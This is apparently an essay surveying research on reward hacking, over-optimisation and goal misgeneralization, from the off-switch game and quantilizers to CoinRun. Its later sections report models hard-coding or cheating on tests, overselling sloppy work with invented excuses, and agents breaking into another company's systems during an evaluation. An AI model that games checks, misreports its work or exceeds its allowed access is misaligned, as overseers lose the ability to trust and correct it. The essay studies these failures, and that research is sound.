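The answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit of information about what a person wants. InstructGPT's labellers made 1.2 million comparisons at the upper estimate, so their answers carry at most 1.2 million bits, or 150 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. Language models also start with a great deal of knowledge about what people want, which they learn from their training text. Whether that is enough is an open question, and how far the argument applies to language models depends heavily on the answer.

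Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if it is much worse than what an ignorant agent would achieve. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen reward would rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that most possible outcomes are nearly worthless to people, that the present world is much better than those, and that the agent knows its environment and finds the exact best policy for its proxy. No existing system meets the last assumption, and they present their result as a warning about systems much more capable than today's.

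### Could happen or likely to happen?

Proving that a disastrous proxy exists doesn't show that training will produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Calculating the probability of a catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them, and changing the language can make the calculated probability almost anything.

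However, rare errors matter more with a capable agent. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in 10,000, scoring it above any good answer. If a program generates ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that it keeps a bad one is 0.1%. The chance rises to 9.5% with 1,000 answers and 99.3% with 50,000, even though the reward model is equally accurate in all three cases. Underrating a good answer is less dangerous, because the agent just avoids that answer.

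How likely a bad outcome is therefore depends on how common such errors are in real rewards and how hard agents search, and only experiments can settle that. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Alexander Pan and co-authors wrote proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some cases the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then collapsed. Pan and co-authors designed the proxies to study this problem, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary designers run into it.

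### Over-optimisation in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimising harder against an imperfect reward model. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model, called the gold model, instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's judgements, optimised a language model against these proxies, and tracked its scores from both the proxies and the gold model.

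As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. With this method, the improvement in the gold score closely followed the formula

$$d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model. The improvement peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the formula gives no improvement at all. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

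The experiment shows that, like the video site's revenue, a proxy learned from comparisons can be good enough for moderate optimisation but harmful when optimised further. But the gold model was also a reward model, so comparing the smaller proxy with it could not reveal where both differed from what people prefer. The language models were also small by today's standards.

### Reward hacking since 2025

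Newer models have provided evidence from realistic tasks, especially programming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs on one set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. METR suggested that o3 may have cheated more on the research tasks because it could usually see the scoring program. If so, how trustworthy a model looks can depend on how much it knows about the scorer.

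*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating more directly by altering the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so any pass counts as cheating. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. These tasks are artificial, and a model might reasonably guess that the tests show what the user really wants. Still, a result that high makes it hard to believe that such behaviour is rare in models trained with rewards from tests.

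In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into another company's systems. METR (August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide less systematic evidence in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, a video game agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to feign success. The researchers argue that building on large language models hasn't solved the problem and can make it worse. Such a collection can show that many kinds of system find loopholes, but not how often, because it leaves out agents that behaved as intended.

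Some failures are also hard for a program to count. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 doing sloppy work, overselling it, and inventing excuses for stopping early. He noticed this mostly on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and he says his way of using the models probably makes it more common or more visible. We would expect this pattern if training rewarded work that looked finished, but one person's impressions can't establish the cause. Hacking in training may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere, according to a paper that *AI Safety at the Frontier* featured in November 2025.

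### Stopping before the proxy fails

If optimising a nearly correct reward causes harm, one remedy is to optimise it less. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation to prevent reward hacking. Marklund and colleagues go further, arguing that under their conditions, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

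It is difficult to find the right amount of optimization. The video site should stop between two and three units of revenue, but no change in the proxy marks that point. To find it, the designer has to measure well-being, which she probably left out because it was hard to measure. Gao and his co-authors could find the peak only because they had a gold score. A company can approximate a gold score by asking people to judge a sample of answers carefully during training, then stop when the ratings fall. This works for faults that careful people can see.

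Many companies also penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In experiments by Gao and his co-authors, this penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. For a given distance from the original model, it didn't improve the gold score.

Limiting how far ahead an agent plans can help when the reward is right but the simulator is slightly wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that even then, the simulator will reverse the ranking of some policies, apart from trivial and equivalent cases. But the paper also gives a planning horizon within which no large reversals occur, which is enough if small ones are acceptable. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, the simulator's probabilities are off by at most one percentage point, and the designer will accept any reversal unless the gap between the two policies is more than 1 both in the simulator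 and in reality. The safe horizon is then 11 steps (a discount factor of about 0.91), which is much shorter than most of the driving and robotics tasks that people care about.

### Choosing from the good options at random

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in 2016, called a quantilizer. The agent starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in its place, and picks at random from the top-scoring few percent instead of taking the option with the highest score.

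In the railway example with ten switches, suppose the agent wrongly rates one disastrous configuration highest and rates the other 1,023 correctly. A maximiser always chooses the disaster. A quantilizer that picks uniformly at random from the top 10% has about 102 configurations to choose from, so its chance of disaster is about 1%, which is far better but still more risk than a railway would accept.

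A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of options can make any option at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If a person doing the job would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer will cause one at most one time in 100,000, however wrong the proxy is. The designer can rely on this limit without knowing where the proxy's errors are, but the base distribution must already be safe, and the risk adds up if the agent makes thousands of decisions.

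The same limit applies to good options. Dharna and colleagues describe AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which broke the conventions of Go and turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have played it about one time in 10,000. A quantilizer picking from the top tenth of human moves would have played it at most one time in 1,000. People who want an agent to discover things they would never have thought of can't get that from a quantilizer based on their own behaviour.

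### Agents that remain unsure of the reward

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and co-authors would have the agent treat the reward as something it doesn't fully know. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot has a plan and can carry it out, switch itself off, or propose it to a person who can stop it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of

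$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1.$$

If the robot waits and she allows the plan only when it is good, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore does best by letting her decide, even though its only objective is to maximise her reward. A robot that was certain of its proxy would gain nothing by waiting.

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e, which is better than acting as long as she is wrong less than about 46% of the time. If the robot were more confident in the plan, she would have to be more reliable for waiting to be better. At a 95% chance that the plan is good, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so an error rate of 10% is too high.

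Russell's central argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) is that machines should be uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. Inverse reward design applies the same principle by treating a written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. In one example, a designer writes a robot's reward with grass and dirt paths in mind and doesn't think of lava. When the robot encounters lava, it infers that the reward doesn't show whether crossing is acceptable, and if it is designed to be cautious, it goes around.

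Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support a related remedy, in which the person keeps changing the proxy as the world changes. After the video site has gained two units of revenue, its owner could switch to a proxy that rewards well-being, then switch back when users have recovered. In theory this produces value even if the robot is as unhelpful as the current proxy allows. For this to work, the owner must notice in time that well-being has fallen, and the robot must accept the new proxy.

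Uncertainty about the reward gives the robot a reason to accept an instruction to shut down, but Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018 that a design mistake may make the robot rule out the true reward from the start. As it learns, it can become confident in a wrong reward and ignore the instruction. If the railway agent considers various penalties for delays but none for crashes, no amount of evidence about delays will make it hesitate before turning both trains.

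## Whether training on the right reward produces the wanted agent

The railway agent went wrong because the true reward wasn't among those it considered. The fifth premise is that if a designer has the true reward, which ranks every lottery as she does, and trains an agent on it directly, she will get the agent she wanted.

A reward function ranks every policy, but training produces only one, based on the situations that came up in training. Suppose the goal in Knox's grid is always in the top right corner during training. "Go to the goal" and "go to the top right corner" are different policies, but they collect the same rewards. If the goal later moves to the bottom left, a robot with the second policy still goes to the top right. The reward function would give that trip a low score, but training is over, so the score no longer changes the policy.

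Go programs mostly avoid this problem because a match has the same board and rules as the training games. A delivery robot or an office assistant will eventually face situations that its training didn't include.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

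The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports results from a similar test. The standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of the levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. An agent running to the right will often hit a coin by accident. The paper suggests that the small difference may exist only because the standard agent is better at staying alive and not getting stuck.

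Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going. They also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and its highest values were for positions just before the wall. Training on the same correct reward had therefore produced a policy that moved right and a critic that valued the wall, and neither had learned about the coin.

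The reward was correct in both training and testing. It gave 10 for the coin and nothing for reaching the end of the level, so an agent that ran past the coin scored 0, whereas an agent that hacks its reward gets a high score. Changing the reward values wouldn't have helped. A penalty of 500 for reaching the end without the coin, for example, would almost never have applied in training, because the agent could hardly get there without touching the coin.

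Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues found a subtler failure in a maze where an agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than only as a means to open chests.

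### How rare the telling cases can be

Two per cent was enough in CoinRun, but that figure doesn't carry over to other tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training levels the cheese was in the top left corner. Suppose it is somewhere else in 1% of them, and the mouse gets 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise:

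| Policy | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Average in training | Average if the cheese is always elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

Real training rarely finds the exact best policy. Training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum can end with a policy of going to the corner, which is worthless once the cheese moves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal when the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is smaller than the allowed shortfall from the maximum. The theorem shows that training could end at such a policy, but not that it will.

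In the experiments with standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. This threshold was also about 10% in a version of the keys and chests maze, and about 1% in a third environment, where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

The proposed remedy keeps the reward but changes which levels the agent trains on. A second program, the adversary, looks for the levels with the highest regret, meaning those where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is elsewhere, so the adversary gives it more levels with the cheese elsewhere. If the adversary always finds the highest-regret levels, a policy whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable also earns a return within that margin of the best possible,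 however the mix of levels changes later.

The most advanced version worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But it relied on a program that solved each maze to find the best possible return, which nobody could compute for most real tasks. In the keys and chests maze, the same adversary with a more realistic estimate of regret did worse than standard training. The method also needs a reward that stays reliable in unusual situations, where a designer is most likely to have made mistakes.

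### Training history

Companies train language models in several stages, with different objectives, so what an agent learns may also depend on what it learned before. Brown and Young studied this with 108 agents in small mazes (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Each agent learned to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then trained on another object in a second stage. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

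The agents had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although nothing in their training had required it. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which object that agent would choose more often. The agents therefore did not seem to behave erratically on unfamiliar pairs or to pursue whatever their latest reward had favoured.

Those preferences depended on the agents' whole training history. After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first goal, even when those features no longer earned reward. If both goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences substantially, even though the rewards were the same.

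Some of the results, such as whether an agent follows shape or colour, depend on the set-up. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, and when it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward didn't distinguish between the two features, so the preference came from the network and the way it learned.

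Brown and Young used a simple model to predict much of this behaviour from the training history, so it isn't arbitrary. It is unknown whether similar rules hold for language models. Brown and Young cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), among others, on unexpected and often concerning behaviour in leading AI systems, particularly after further training on new objectives.

### Is reward what the agent pursues?

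Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that people misunderstand what a reward does. In the simplest form of the training he had in mind, a program completes a run, adds up the return G, and adjusts the network's internal numbers θ for each action a that it took in a situation s:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

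The last factor is the direction of change that makes that action more likely in that situation, and η is a small number that limits the step size. The return appears only as a multiplier. When the CoinRun agent gets its coin, every press of "right" on the way becomes more likely, whether or not the coin influenced the agent's choice to press it.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is recognising rubbish and moving an arm, so each press strengthens those skills. Later, the robot may work out what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, so less rubbish would reach the bin.

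Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner argues that this needn't produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object, agents that seek red objects do equally well. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim, so selection for something needn't produce a desire for it, though this example doesn't show how often it does.

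Turner concludes that a reward isn't a statement of what the designer wants, only a schedule for strengthening some kinds of behaviour. This conclusion is stronger than it needs to be. A reward can rank lotteries exactly as the designer does and still work poorly for training, and she can use it to compare finished policies even if she trains with something else. But his argument does undermine the assumption that training on a reward that captures her preferences will produce an agent that shares them.

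The main objection is that some agents do pursue reward. Turner limited his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. AlphaZero, for instance, searches through possible continuations and favours moves with the best estimated result. This is best described as pursuing a win, which is what its reward measures. Even a method without built-in search might train a network that learns to plan internally, and those plans could aim at reward.

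A language model has read about rewards before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen thoughts about them from the outset. Turner had assumed that an agent would form other aims before it had any idea of reward. He has since accepted this point about language models, though he still expects that ordinary training won't produce an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing its task.

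Cheating on tests doesn't settle whether models aim at reward itself. A model that hard-codes the expected answers may only be aiming to pass the tests, which tends to earn reward. The OpenAI agents that apparently broke into another company's systems to learn how a scorer worked seem closer to the reward-seeking that Turner doubted, but understanding the scorer would help with either aim.

In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes explains why a planning agent might not follow its reward. The agent has to judge a plan before carrying it out, so it uses a learned estimate of value, which can be wrong about new kinds of plan. He gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. The drug would trigger the brain's reward, but their learned values count against taking it. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the reward.

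Byrnes also worries about the opposite failure, in which training fits an agent's motives to the reward so closely that the agent exploits every mistake in the reward. A designer would want the closest possible fit only if she knew her reward was exactly right, which she rarely will.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

In CoinRun, the agent failed after the researchers moved the coin. In the experiment described in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, the model was evaluated on the same kind of problems it was trained on, and training on correct answers still had the wrong effect. Ariana Azarbal, who ran the experiment, gave the language model GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests each. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by cheating, for example by handling that test's input as a special case.

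The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant cheating, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They then trained it on 146 answers they had checked were honest. Training made the model cheat less when the prompt included the original instruction, but when the prompt left it out, the model cheated significantly more than before on new problems from the same set.

The answers and their labels were the same in both cases, so the likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Without the instruction in the prompt, the model was probably learning to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to, and this outweighed the effect of the honest answers.

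Even with a correct reward, what a model learns depends on the training situations, their order and the prompts, all of which the designer has to choose. Correct rewards are still worth pursuing, since the CoinRun agent learned to find the coin under the same reward once its levels were varied enough.

The coding result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers fine-tuned the model on selected answers instead of using reinforcement learning, and they confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it. Training without the instruction also increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before training. Every model still cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it. The researchers say the effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

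The labels were arguably imperfect. They were based only on the finished program, not the reasoning behind it, so they left out something that matters to a designer who cares why a model behaves well. She could penalise reasoning about how to cheat, but the model might then learn to stop writing it down.
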